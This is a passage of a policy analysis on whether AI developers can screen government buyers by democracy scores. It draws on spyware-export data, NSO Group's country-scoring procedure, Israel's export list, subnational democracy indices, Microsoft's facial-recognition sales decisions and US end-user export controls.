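*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied which countries import surveillance AI and when. The researchers collected records of export deals from around the world, including about 200 for Chinese facial recognition and about 130 for American. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the Chinese technology, especially in years of domestic unrest. These countries showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese products.

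The buyers' institutions also tended to get worse around the time of the imports. The cameras may not have caused this, because a government frightened by protests might buy cameras and sack judges for the same reason. But the timing is still a problem for a gate, since a government may be most likely to ask for surveillance tools during a crisis, when last year's score is most out of date.

### A two-by-two table for spyware

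*Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) has the best available data on misuse. It lists 74 governments that obtained commercial spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. Police use forensics tools to copy everything from confiscated phones. For each country, the inventory gives one of the four regime categories and a sentence or so on what the government bought or did.

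The list of buyers has 44 autocracies and 30 democracies. V-Dem counted 89 autocracies and 90 democracies for 2022, so the list includes about half of the world's autocracies and a third of its democracies.

To test a gate, somebody has to decide which descriptions amount to misuse. A reasonable rule is to count a country if the description reports political surveillance or persecution, such as spying on journalists, activists, opposition politicians or minorities. Spain counts, because its government targeted Catalan politicians. Canada doesn't, because the only use described is in ten police investigations. With this rule, a gate that admitted every democracy and refused every autocracy would have produced these results:

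| | Clear misuse | No clear misuse | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admitted (democracies) | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| Refused (autocracies) | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Total | 37 | 37 | 74 |

The gate would have admitted 13 of the 37 countries with clear misuse, a wrong admission rate of 35%. It would have refused 20 of the other 37, a wrong refusal rate of 54%. This is only slightly better than choosing 30 of the 74 countries at random, which would on average have admitted 41% of the misusers and refused 59% of the rest.

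The rates of misuse are also close. The inventory describes clear misuse in 43% of the democracies and 55% of the autocracies. If the two groups really misused the tools equally often, chance would produce a gap at least this big about a third of the time.

The result depends heavily on how the doubtful cases are counted. Another 13 descriptions, 11 of them for autocracies, hint at abuse without clearly reporting it. For example, Bangladesh's tools went to a police unit with a record of abductions and torture, but the inventory doesn't describe what the unit did with them. If the doubtful cases count as misuse, the misuse rates become 50% for democracies and 80% for autocracies, a gap that chance no longer explains well. The wrong admission rate falls to 30% and the wrong refusal rate to 38%.

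Dividing the countries into all four categories shows where the democracy gate goes wrong.

| Category | Buyers | Clear misuse | Clear or possible misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal democracy | 14 | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |
| Electoral democracy | 16 | 9 (56%) | 10 (63%) |
| Electoral autocracy | 31 | 16 (52%) | 24 (77%) |
| Closed autocracy | 13 | 8 (62%) | 11 (85%) |

On the strict count, electoral democracies did no better than electoral autocracies. The electoral democracies include Colombia, Mexico, Panama and Poland. Panama's former president is accused of using Pegasus, the best-known commercial spyware, against political enemies, business rivals and a mistress. These countries had real elections, but elections give a president little reason to avoid spying on the opposition, and perhaps some reason to do it.

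Liberal democracies did much better, which fits the earlier argument that courts and civil liberties protect petitioners more than elections do. A gate that admitted only liberal democracies would have let in 4 of the 37 misusers (11%), but it would have refused 27 of the 37 other countries (73%). With only 14 liberal democracies in the data, reclassifying two or three would change these results a lot. Israel, for example, counts as a misuser because of press reports about its police, but an official inquiry later disputed much of that reporting.

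### Why the true rates could be quite different

The table counts misuse that somebody exposed. A Spanish or Polish journalist whose phone has been hacked can take it to a laboratory, publish the findings and demand an inquiry. A journalist in Turkmenistan who did this would probably go to prison. So the data may miss more misuse in autocracies:

Reported rate = true rate × chance that misuse comes to light

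If misuse came to light 90% of the time in democracies and 60% of the time in autocracies, the reported rates of 43% and 55% would mean true rates of 48% and 91%. A democracy score would then be a very useful predictor of misuse. Nobody knows the real chances of exposure, so these figures only show how much misuse could be hidden.

Some misuse comes to light without a free press at home. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examines phones from many countries, and exiles can talk to foreign newspapers. In 2015 hackers stole 400 gigabytes of files from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team. The files revealed both democratic and autocratic customers, but a customer list doesn't show whose phones a government hacked.

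Later reports have already changed some of the entries. In 2023 Amnesty International linked Vietnam to attempts to hack American politicians and journalists, and in 2024 it found that Serbian police had used phone-unlocking tools on activists and a journalist. The inventory describes no clear misuse in either country. In Italy, one of the doubtful democracies, journalists and activists learned in 2025 that spyware had targeted their phones. Counting all three as misusers would raise the rates to 47% for democracies and 59% for autocracies, so the gap would hardly change.

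A different bias makes democracies look worse than they are. If an agency uses spyware lawfully and quietly, journalists have nothing to report, and the inventory may never include it. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's work on spyware, found that at least 14 EU countries had acquired Pegasus. The inventory links only seven EU countries to NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus. If the missing customers were mostly democracies that used it lawfully, the true rate of misuse among democratic buyers would be lower than 43%.

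The buyers aren't a random sample of governments either. Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom aren't among them, and some powerful states build their own hacking tools. A gate applies only to governments that want to buy, so studying buyers makes sense, but these buyers wanted to break into phones. A ministry buying AI to clear a backlog of residence permits may be much less likely to misuse it.

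The regime labels also come from around the end of the period, although some of the purchases happened a decade earlier. This probably makes the gate look more accurate than it would have been, because a government that spies on its opponents is likely to get a lower democracy score later. V-Dem still classed El Salvador as a democracy when somebody began hacking Salvadoran journalists with Pegasus in 2020, but the table lists it as an autocracy and therefore as a correct refusal.

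### NSO Group's country score

NSO Group used a gate based on public indices and described it in some detail. This gate is the closest known precedent for the proposal to restrict AI sales by democracy score.

NSO adopted a human rights policy in September 2019 and a screening procedure in April 2020. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) lists EIU, Freedom House and the World Bank's governance indicators among the sources for a numerical score for each customer's country. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) gives a fuller list of nine external sources, which also cover press freedom, corruption, civil society, peace and state fragility. Compliance staff combined them into a Country Score from 1 to 100. They then graded the proposed sale from A to D, using factors such as the product, the type of agency and the length of the licence.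 Together, the two grades determined the level of risk:

| Country Score | Sale graded A | Sale graded B | Sale graded C | Sale graded D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 60 | Low | Low | Moderate | No sale |
| 46–60 | Low | Moderate | Elevated | No sale |
| 26–45 | Moderate | Moderate | Elevated | No sale |
| Below 25 | No sale | No sale | No sale | No sale |

In 2021 the company raised the minimum score from 20 to 25. It also kept a list of countries it would never sell to, which had 58 names by the end of 2023. It rejected about 15% of new opportunities for Pegasus in the year to April 2021, and about 10% of new opportunities from 2021 to 2023.

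NSO's method had some good features. It used several indices, graded the sale separately from the country, and required a review every year. But NSO didn't publish the weights or the countries' scores, so outsiders can't check which countries passed or why.

Combining so many indices also lets high scores for stability and control of corruption offset a low score for rights. Suppose a well-run autocracy gets 20 out of 100 for rights and 70 for each of the other two. With equal weights, its overall score is 53, more than double the minimum, even though its critics are the people most at risk from spyware. NSO may have weighted the parts differently, but the example shows why a seller worried about repression should set a separate minimum for rights.

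NSO's Pegasus spyware caused a worldwide scandal in July 2021, when the Pegasus Project, a group of media organisations, obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had reportedly selected. According to Feldstein and Kot, the group identified more than 1,000 people in over 50 countries, including 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists and more than 600 politicians and officials. The customers linked to abuses included closed autocracies such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but also Mexico, Poland and Spain. In Spain, spyware from NSO or its competitor Candiru targeted or infected the phones of more than 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement between 2017 and 2020.

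Most of the Spanish cases and much of the abuse elsewhere happened before NSO introduced the score, so they are weak evidence about how well it worked. But some abuse continued under the new procedure. Citizen Lab and its partners found that Pegasus had infected the phones of Salvadoran journalists until November 2021 and of Thai democracy activists in 2020 and 2021. NSO may have signed those customers before it introduced the score, but its annual reviews should have given it another chance to stop supplying them.

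NSO Group reports that between January 2021 and the end of 2023 it ended its dealings with six customers after investigations pointed to possible systematic misuse. It had 60 customers in 2021 and 56 in 2023, so it dropped roughly one in ten over three years. It doesn't name the six, so it's impossible to tell whether their countries had low democracy scores.

In 2021 NSO Group also claimed that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus. The figure is almost worthless as a measure of misuse, because people can't complain about spyware they haven't noticed. NSO couldn't see whom its customers were targeting and generally learned of a problem from journalists, campaigners or whistleblowers.

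The procedure also reduced checks on buyers in high-scoring countries. In the year to April 2021, about half of the potential sales were in the lowest-risk countries, and NSO approved them without extra safeguards. According to Feldstein and Kot, Israel's export authority normally required a human rights assessment for each application, but not for EU members. Spain would have scored well on almost any democracy index, so it would have received the least scrutiny from both the seller and the regulator. Wrongly admitting a buyer does more damage if passing the gate also exempts that buyer from further checks.

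### Israel cuts its list from 102 countries to 37

In November 2021, four months after the Pegasus Project, Israel's defence ministry reportedly cut the list of countries that could buy Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37. The list comes from a press report, not an official document: Orbach (2021), *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*, in the business newspaper *Calcalist*. Reuters (2021) noted that the newspaper didn't disclose its sources. The ministry refused to "specify its policy for supervising defense exports", according to MediaNama, an Indian news site.

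The Hacker News (2021) reproduced the full list of 37 countries. They are all the EU countries except Hungary and Poland, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. The list no longer includes Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries* described the remaining countries as "proven democracies". That is roughly true, except that V-Dem already classed India as an electoral autocracy. India stayed on the list even though the Pegasus Project had just reported widespread targeting there. Chile, Uruguay and Taiwan were liberal democracies but were not on the list. Like the American list for AI chips, Israel's list resembles one based on a democracy score, but friendship and trade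 probably influenced the choice.

Comparing the list with the spyware inventory gives another test. It leaves 73 buyers, because Israel can't be on its own export list.

| | Clear misuse | No clear misuse | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On Israel's list of 37 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Not on the list | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Total | 36 | 37 | 73 |

The officials' choices had a wrong admission rate of 8% and a wrong refusal rate of 68%. A gate that admitted only liberal democracies would have had the same wrong admission rate on these countries and a wrong refusal rate of 73%. So the officials did about as well as a strict published score, and both kept out misusers far better than a gate that admitted every democracy, mainly because they refused most countries.

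The comparison favours Israel, because its officials drew up the list after the Pegasus Project had exposed several of the worst customers. Scandals that broke later are a fairer test. The list left out Poland, where Citizen Lab found Pegasus on the phones of opposition figures in December 2021. But it included Spain and Greece, where scandals became public in 2022. Greek intelligence had spied on an investigative journalist and on Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader.

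The list wouldn't have stopped the Greek case anyway. The spyware was Predator, made by Cytrox, part of the Intellexa group of companies, which had offices in Greece and Cyprus. In 't Veld observed that whenever Israel tightened its export licensing, several companies moved their export departments to Europe, particularly Cyprus. Bangladesh wasn't on Israel's approved list, but Feldstein and Kot describe how an Intellexa company used a Cypriot subsidiary to sell a phone interception system to the country's telecommunications monitoring centre. A country gate only works if sellers can't avoid it by opening an office somewhere else.

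NSO had customers in 40 countries in 2021 and 31 at the end of 2023. The shorter list may have contributed to the fall, but the United States also blacklisted the company in November 2021, which badly damaged its business. Feldstein and Kot doubt that human rights played much part in Israeli licensing even after the cut. They point out that Israel stopped Ukraine from buying Pegasus, reportedly to avoid provoking Russia.

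Another Israeli company, Paragon, promised to sell its spyware only to the United States and other democracies. In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that hackers had used the spyware to target about 90 people, including journalists and activists, and Paragon soon ended its contracts with Italian agencies. An Italian parliamentary committee later confirmed that the intelligence services had spied on activists who rescue migrants at sea, but found that the surveillance was legally authorised. If the committee is right, Italian law allowed the kind of surveillance that a seller might want to prevent, even though all the main indices rate Italy highly.

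The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), which tracks companies' human rights records, warned investors that promises to "only sell to democracies" are "reputational cover, not risk controls". That seems right for promises that aren't enforced. But the spyware data suggest that a strict gate keeps out many misusers, so it could still be useful as part of a larger check.

### From spyware to AI models

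All this evidence concerns repression, though it also bears somewhat on how leaders hold on to power, since many of the targets were opposition politicians. It can't show whether a democracy score predicts attacks on other countries, terrorism or a catastrophic accident with an AI system. Diversion needs separate evidence too, because the sales through Cyprus show that companies evade export rules, not which governments pass on what they buy.

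The share of buyers who misuse AI models should be lower than the share who misuse spyware, because a language model has thousands of harmless uses and spyware has few. But each misuse of a model could do more harm. NSO designed Pegasus to attack chosen phones one at a time, while a model can search several million case files in an afternoon and find everyone who signed a petition.

How much the seller can see and control after the sale also matters. Pegasus customers kept their targets secret, but NSO could still disconnect a customer when journalists discovered abuse. An AI seller has less control than NSO did if it hands over model weights, and usually more if it provides hosted access. The 8% to 35% of misusers that these gates let through might therefore be tolerable for closely monitored hosted access, but would be very hard to accept for weights.

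### Scores designed for digital repression

A seller might get better results from an index that measures repression online. Freedom House publishes one called *Freedom on the Net*, which NSO used as one of its sources. In Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, Freedom House researchers advise companies that supply government AI projects to investigate human rights risks, particularly in countries the index rates Not Free.

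Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), the latest edition, found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the 16th year in a row. It covers 38 countries from June 2025 to May 2026, with scores from 9 out of 100 for Iran to 91 for Estonia, according to VPNLab.io's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026). Conditions got worse in 16 countries and better in 8.

In *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) reported that the United States scored 73, four points above the Partly Free category. One reason for the score was that federal authorities had carried out mass surveillance of online activists, which is close to what the seller fears from the interior ministry. An index that takes points off for such surveillance is more relevant than one that rewards high turnout.

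A seller couldn't use Freedom on the Net as a worldwide gate because it leaves out most countries. It has also become harder to produce. The American government used to pay for much of the work. Hendrix and Jahangir explain that after the government cut this funding, Freedom House relied on summaries written by its own staff and consulted independent experts on only some of the countries. A seller also can't use the report to prove that Freedom House's main democracy ratings predict digital repression, because Freedom House produces both, using some of the same questions.

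A pilot index of 27 countries combines 29 indicators related to AI with 88 related to the health of democracy to estimate how vulnerable each country's democracy is to being weakened by AI. Denmark has the best score (86.2) and China the worst (28.6). The index is designed to penalise authoritarian states more heavily at any given level of AI capability. That may be sensible, but it means autocracies score low partly by assumption, so their scores can't count as evidence that they misuse AI more.

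The pilot also has the familiar problem that rankings depend on the formula. New Zealand ranks 10th with an ordinary average but 19th with a geometric one, which gives more weight to a country's weakest area. And the index measures a danger to a country's democracy, not the danger that one of its ministries will misuse a product. A strong democracy could get an excellent score and still have a police force that spies on activists.

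Better evidence would have to come from the sellers. A company that hosts models for governments could record each country's score on the day of the sale and later publish how many accounts it investigated and closed at each score level, without naming the customers. NSO's reports for 2021 and 2023 had some of these counts, though not broken down by score. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, pointed out that the company's newest report, from January 2026, leaves out how many customers it rejected, investigated or dropped.

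## Looking inside the country

NSO graded the sale separately from the country because one government contains many possible customers. An interior ministry that wants to search its case files gets the same democracy score as the children's hospital in the same city, the provincial police and the intelligence service. Sharing a score is a large problem if buyers in one country behave more differently from each other than countries do.

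Suppose a seller somehow knew the chance that each of ten agencies would misuse a model. The agencies belong to two invented countries.

| Agency | Northland | Southland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health ministry | 2% | 10% |
| Tax office | 5% | 20% |
| Residence permit office | 8% | 25% |
| Police | 25% | 60% |
| Intelligence service | 40% | 85% |
| Average | 16% | 40% |

A gate based on the averages would admit Northland and refuse Southland. The seller would make five sales and could expect 0.80 cases of misuse, which is the sum of Northland's five risks. If it instead sold to every agency with a risk of 20% or less, it would still make five sales, three in Northland and two in Southland, but could expect only 0.45 cases.

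The type of agency accounts for 70% of the variation in the ten risks and the country for only 22%, though every agency in Southland is riskier than its counterpart in Northland. Nobody seems to have measured these proportions for real buyers of AI. The national score would be a much better guide to risk if agencies within a country were more alike, and there is a serious argument, discussed below, that they are more alike in autocracies.

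### Undemocratic provinces

In 1993 the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell wrote about "brown areas" in Latin America's new democracies, places where the rule of law was missing. Edward Gibson, Agustina Giraudy and others later studied whole provinces that stayed undemocratic after the national government became democratic. Eaton and Giraudy review this research for Argentina, Brazil and Mexico in *What Can Latin America Tell Us about Subnational Democratic Erosion*. Governors there have kept power by controlling electoral commissions, redrawing districts and limiting the opposition's freedom to organise. These governors have come from the left, the right and the centre, and in some provinces a single family has ruled for decades.

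Formosa, in northern Argentina, is one of the provinces on their list. Gildo Insfrán became governor there in 1995 and won an eighth term in 2023. V-Dem classifies Argentina as an electoral democracy, so a rule that allowed sales to all democracies would let Formosa's provincial police buy a model.

Local governments buy this kind of technology too. The stolen Hacking Team files showed that the spyware company's Mexican customers included the states of Puebla and Jalisco. Giraudy had classed both as undemocratic in the early 2000s. That was about a decade before the sales, and scholars base the label mainly on how a state runs its elections, so it doesn't prove that either state misused the spyware. But it suggests that a seller should have looked beyond Mexico's national score.

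A national government can sometimes protect people from their governor. Argentine and Mexican presidents can remove governors and have done so. But a president may prefer to keep a governor who delivers votes, and the replacement can be just as authoritarian. American presidents cannot remove governors. Eaton and Giraudy argue that this is one of several reasons undemocratic states are easier to sustain under American institutions than under Latin American ones, though they do not think any American state is fully undemocratic today.

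National indices mostly ignore differences within a country. *Measuring Subnational Democracy* (McMann 2016) introduced 22 V-Dem measures meant to capture them. V-Dem asks its experts what local elections are like on average, how much they vary, and which areas stand out. Scoring every local government was impossible, since Brazil alone has 5,562 municipalities. By 2012, local elections were fairer in some areas than in others in nearly 60% of countries.

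McMann compared the measures with 41 sets of findings from earlier research, and in every case V-Dem's experts also reported above-average unevenness in elections. But the comparison can't show whether V-Dem's experts also report unevenness where there is hardly any, because all the earlier researchers had found unevenness. The test is also weaker because more than half of the findings concern Mexico or Argentina, which specialists had already studied closely.

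V-Dem asks experts to name the areas with the worst elections, but it doesn't ask them to name the areas with the weakest civil liberties, to avoid tiring them. For the areas with the weakest civil liberties, the experts give only the share of the population living there and what the areas have in common, such as being rural. A seller worried about petitioners can therefore learn that rights are much weaker in part of the country without learning whether its buyer is in that part.

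Political freedom can vary within autocracies too. About 30% of the countries where elections or civil liberties were uneven across the country in 2012 had authoritarian national governments. Turkey is an electoral autocracy, but the opposition has run Istanbul's city government since 2019. Under a rule based on national democracy scores, the city couldn't buy the model, which might be unfair to a housing department that wanted help with paperwork. But police arrested Istanbul's elected mayor in March 2025, so the seller would have to consider who might control the city and its copy of the model a year after the sale.

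National and local democracy can also change in opposite directions. *Multilevel regime decoupling* uses V-Dem data to show that this happened in 20% of cases in the 1990s and 43% from 2010 to 2022. When a country's score falls, a provincial buyer there may therefore be no more dangerous than before, and may even have become more democratic.

### Scores for American states

If the national average is the problem, the seller could look for a score for each province. A few such indices exist. *Conceptualizing and measuring subnational democracy across Indian states* (2019) covers 1985 to 2013, using changes of government, competition, autonomy and clean elections. The best-known American version is the State Democracy Index, which Grumbach built from 51 indicators for 2000 to 2018 in *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (2022). Grumbach's *State Democracy Index 2.0* extends it to 2023.

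The indicators include how long people wait to vote, whether prisoners and former prisoners can vote, and how far district boundaries favour one party. A statistical model gives more weight to indicators that are more strongly related to the others. North Carolina and Wisconsin were among the most democratic states in 2000 and near the bottom by 2018. In North Carolina's 2018 congressional elections, Republicans won about 50.3% of the two-party vote and 10 of the 13 seats. Grumbach found that full Republican control of a state's government lowered its score by nearly half a standard deviation, while polarisation and changes in the racial make-up of the population made little difference.

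*The Myth of Measuring Democracy*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, attacked an earlier draft of the index that had 61 indicators. Sixteen of them measured gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party, which Republicans had recently done more than Democrats. Even if every indicator had equal weight, gerrymandering would have made up 26% of the index. The article also objected that the index lowers states' scores for policies most voters support, such as requiring identification at the polls.

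Grumbach discusses the second problem in the published paper. A majority can vote for something undemocratic, such as taking the vote away from a minority, and anyone building an index has to decide whether that makes the state more or less democratic. Grumbach's index counts both responsiveness to public opinion and ease of voting, which is more a compromise than a solution. Grumbach also got very similar results from a simple average of the indicators, but that doesn't fully answer the first objection, about weights, because an average also gives more influence to a practice with many indicators.

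An AI seller doesn't need to settle most of this dispute. Gerrymandering matters a great deal to voters in North Carolina, but it is weak evidence of how a sheriff there would use a language model. Grumbach's broader version of the index, which adds imprisonment, criminal justice and protections for journalists' sources, would be more useful. But for most countries, the seller won't find local scores of any kind.

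### Territories that V-Dem scores separately

V-Dem already scores parts of a few states separately. In *Country Coding Units*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) define a "country" in the data as a political unit with some degree of sovereignty, in law or in practice. They consider whether a territory runs its own domestic affairs, has its own constitution, and is governed differently from its surroundings. They stress that a separate score is not a judgement about who owns the territory. The scores for 2025 come from Nord and colleagues' report.

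| Territory | Liberal Democracy Index | Liberal component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Hong Kong | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Tanzania (mainland) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Zanzibar | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Israel | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| West Bank | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Gaza | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Scoring Zanzibar separately from mainland Tanzania changes little, because the gap between them is about the size of the uncertainty in the scores. A separate score matters much more for Hong Kong, which is well above Mexico (0.36) on the liberal component. A seller with a cutoff of 0.4 would sell to a Hong Kong department and refuse a Mexican one. A seller worried about repression has some use for the separate score, because Hong Kong's courts still differ from Beijing's, but the score could mislead a seller worried about diversion. The United States stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination for export controls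 in 2020.

Israel's score describes how Israel governs its own territory, but an Israeli agency can use an AI system on people in the West Bank or Gaza. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Israel's score would have supported selling the unit those services. The West Bank and Gaza have separate scores, which would have counted against the sale, although they reflect Palestinian authorities as well as Israeli ones.

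Coppedge and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants a single score for all three territories can average their scores, perhaps weighting them by population. With roughly 10 million people in Israel, 3 million in the West Bank and 2 million in Gaza, the weighted average on the Liberal Democracy Index is about 0.42, which doesn't reflect conditions in any of the three.

Some places have no score. V-Dem leaves out Macau and generally excludes land occupied in wartime from every score. Crimea counts toward neither Russia's score nor Ukraine's, and Area C, the part of the West Bank under full Israeli control, counts toward none of the three scores in the table. The gate's designer needs a rule for these places. Otherwise, a program may, without warning, give them the score of whichever government placed the order.

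### Microsoft's three decisions

A country's agencies differ in what they can do to people, even within one city. In April 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described three decisions the company had made about selling facial recognition (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2019).

| Proposed use | Microsoft's decision | Reason given | A gate that admits only countries rated Free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
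| Cameras across the capital of a country Freedom House rated Not Free | Refused | It would suppress freedom of assembly | Refuse |
| Cars and body cameras of a California police agency | Refused | Officers would wrongly stop more women and members of minorities | Sell |
| An American prison | Supplied | The setting was limited and safety would improve | Sell |

A country score could have produced the first and third decisions, but no cutoff could have produced all three. The police agency and the prison are in the same country, so any cutoff would admit both or exclude both. Scores for each state wouldn't have caught the California case either, since West Coast states do well on Grumbach's index.

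Even where a country's rating supports the decision Microsoft made, the reasons differ. Smith objected to covering a whole capital with cameras, and the country's rating helps explain why that would be dangerous. But a rule based on the rating alone would also have made Microsoft refuse a hospital in that capital that wanted help reading X-rays.

The Californian agency wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft's developers had trained the system mostly on pictures of white men, so it made more mistakes with everyone else. Better training would have removed that objection. But a more accurate system would have been worse in the Not Free capital, because the police could have identified protesters more reliably. A democracy score is somewhat relevant to the danger to protesters, but not to the accuracy of the product.

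The prison case is the most debatable of the three. A prison is closed and has a known population, so the system couldn't easily spread to the general public. But prisoners can't walk away from the cameras and often find it hard to complain. Microsoft also named none of the customers and chose which decisions to talk about, so outsiders can't check its account or tell how typical these cases were.

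A year later Microsoft replaced this kind of judgement with a rule for a whole type of buyer. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, reported that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to any American police department until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights" to govern it. This is almost the reverse of screening buyers by how democratic their country is, because Microsoft refused a group of agencies in a country rated Free and made sales to them depend on a law about the particular use.

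The same reasoning applies to a language model. A health ministry holds very private records but can't usually arrest anyone. An intelligence service may be able to act on what it finds without the person ever knowing, which makes even good courts less useful. In many countries the interior ministry runs both the residence permit office and the police, so a seller that approves the ministry to clear a backlog of permits should find out whether the police will also have access to the model.

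### Private firms, universities and dissidents

Most organisations in an autocracy aren't part of the government. A test that excludes whole countries blocks sales to the police, but also to a human rights lawyer who wants to use AI to sort witness statements about police conduct. It may harm the lawyer more, because a government agency has the money to find another supplier.

But private ownership doesn't make a buyer independent of the state. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts*, Microsoft had to distance itself from SenseNets, a Chinese facial recognition firm that was a partner in a huge project to track Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A seller that asked only whether SenseNets was a company or a ministry would have missed its role in the project. Universities vary too. Several Chinese universities do weapons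 research for the armed forces, while a literature department in the same country may want a model to translate poems.

In democracies a seller can make the opposite mistake and trust a firm because of its country's high score, which is weak evidence about the firm's owner. TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, admitted in December 2022 that employees had looked up the data of journalists in the United States and Britain to find out who was leaking to them. A seller can check ownership before a sale, but Chinese ownership does not fully explain this case, because some of the employees were in the United States and others in China, and they were apparently protecting the company's secrets rather than the Chinese government's.

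### Can the state take it anyway?

Defenders of the national score can reasonably reply that it matters much less who signs the contract if an autocratic state can make any hospital, university or company hand over what it has. Selling to a hospital would then also mean selling to the secret police, so the country's score would be the right one to use.

The size of this effect depends on how easily the state could get the model. Suppose the buyer's own misuse and the state's are independent. Then:

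Total risk = 1 − (1 − buyer's own risk) × (1 − chance the state gets the model × chance the state misuses it)

Southland's health ministry had a 10% risk of its own, and its police 60%. If the ministry holds the weights and the police have an 80% chance of getting a copy, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.52, or 53%, which is nearly as bad as selling to the police directly. If the ministry has only hosted access, and the seller's monitoring cuts the chance of a useful takeover to 10%, the total risk is 15%, under the seller's limit of 20%. These figures are also invented, but they show why the argument is much stronger for weights.

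The argument also assumes that the state wants the buyer's model. If the police can download an open model that is nearly as good, they gain little by seizing the hospital's. They might still want the hospital's records and everything the model has written about those records.

Firms under autocracies sometimes refuse state demands. Pavel Durov, who founded the Russian social network VKontakte, said that in 2013 the security service demanded data on the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups, and that he refused. Within months he had sold his shares, lost his job as chief executive and left Russia. His refusal may have protected the organisers for a while, but by then he no longer controlled the network or its data.

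China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and people often cite it as proof that no Chinese company can refuse. The law's wording matters less than whether a company could win against the government in court. China's score of 0.14 on V-Dem's liberal component suggests that a company would have little chance.

Democracies compel companies too. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple publicly refused and fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to break into the phone. In early 2025 the British government reportedly gave Apple a secret order to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers. British law barred the company from confirming that the order existed. The United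 Kingdom scores 0.90 on the liberal component, so a high score doesn't mean that a government lacks these powers or uses them openly.

The pandemic is a closer comparison, because two governments collected health data that the police then wanted. Singapore had told people that its contact-tracing system was only for tracing infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could use the data in criminal investigations, and the government then passed a law limiting such use to serious crimes. In Germany, police in Mainz who were investigating a death obtained data from a contact-tracing app, which the law didn't allow. Prosecutors apologised when journalists found out.

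The police got the data in both countries. German law protected the people whose data was in the app, while the law in Singapore already favoured the police, even though Singapore scores a respectable 0.77 on the liberal component. That score doesn't show whether a particular law lets the police take a hospital's data or software, so the seller would have to read the law. The seller should also check whom the law protects. American surveillance law, for example, gives foreigners abroad much weaker protection than Americans.

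The argument for judging buyers by their country's score therefore works best for weights sold into a country like China, where a buyer has little chance of resisting the state. It is much weaker for hosted access, and for countries such as Singapore or Mexico, where a company may win some disputes with the government. A seller who accepts that selling weights to a hospital amounts to selling them to the secret police also has to accept that the same applies to sending weights to a foreign company's local office, including the seller's own.

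## Screening the end user under export control practice

If a country's democracy score isn't enough to decide whether to trust its interior ministry, the seller has to investigate the ministry itself. Exporters of machine tools, chemicals and computers have made such checks for decades because the law requires it. In export control, the end user is the person or body that will finally hold the product, and the end use is what they will do with it.

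To see how the American procedure works, suppose Malaysia's interior ministry, which runs both immigration and the police, wants to keep its case files in its own data centre. It asks an American manufacturer for 50 servers with eight advanced Nvidia chips each, and an AI company for a model to run on them.

### One sale from order to inspection

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters that their obligations depend on the destination and four other facts: what the item is, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient is involved in, such as a weapons programme.

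The manufacturer first classifies the servers by finding them on the government's control list. Servers with advanced AI chips have their own entry. Ordinary office software usually has none, but some rules still apply to it. The regulations contain ten general prohibitions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes three of them as depending on the product and the country. The other seven forbid certain activities, such as supplying a banned buyer, for almost any product.

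The next step is to check the destination. Until November 2026, servers for a Malaysian buyer generally needed no licence. They now need one because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) put Malaysia among five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

The manufacturer then searches the restricted-party lists. The Entity List names organisations that need a licence for some or all American goods, the Denied Persons List names people who have lost their export privileges, and the Unverified List names buyers officials have been unable to check. Another list covers military end users, and the Treasury keeps its own sanctions lists. A careful exporter looks up the ministry, its contractors and the freight company.

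The lists can distinguish between agencies in the same country, which a country score can't do. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List for their part in repressing Uighurs and other minorities. They included Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, 18 local police bureaus under it, and eight companies. But the Malaysian ministry probably isn't on any list, and neither are most agencies that might misuse a model, because officials add names only after they learn of a problem.

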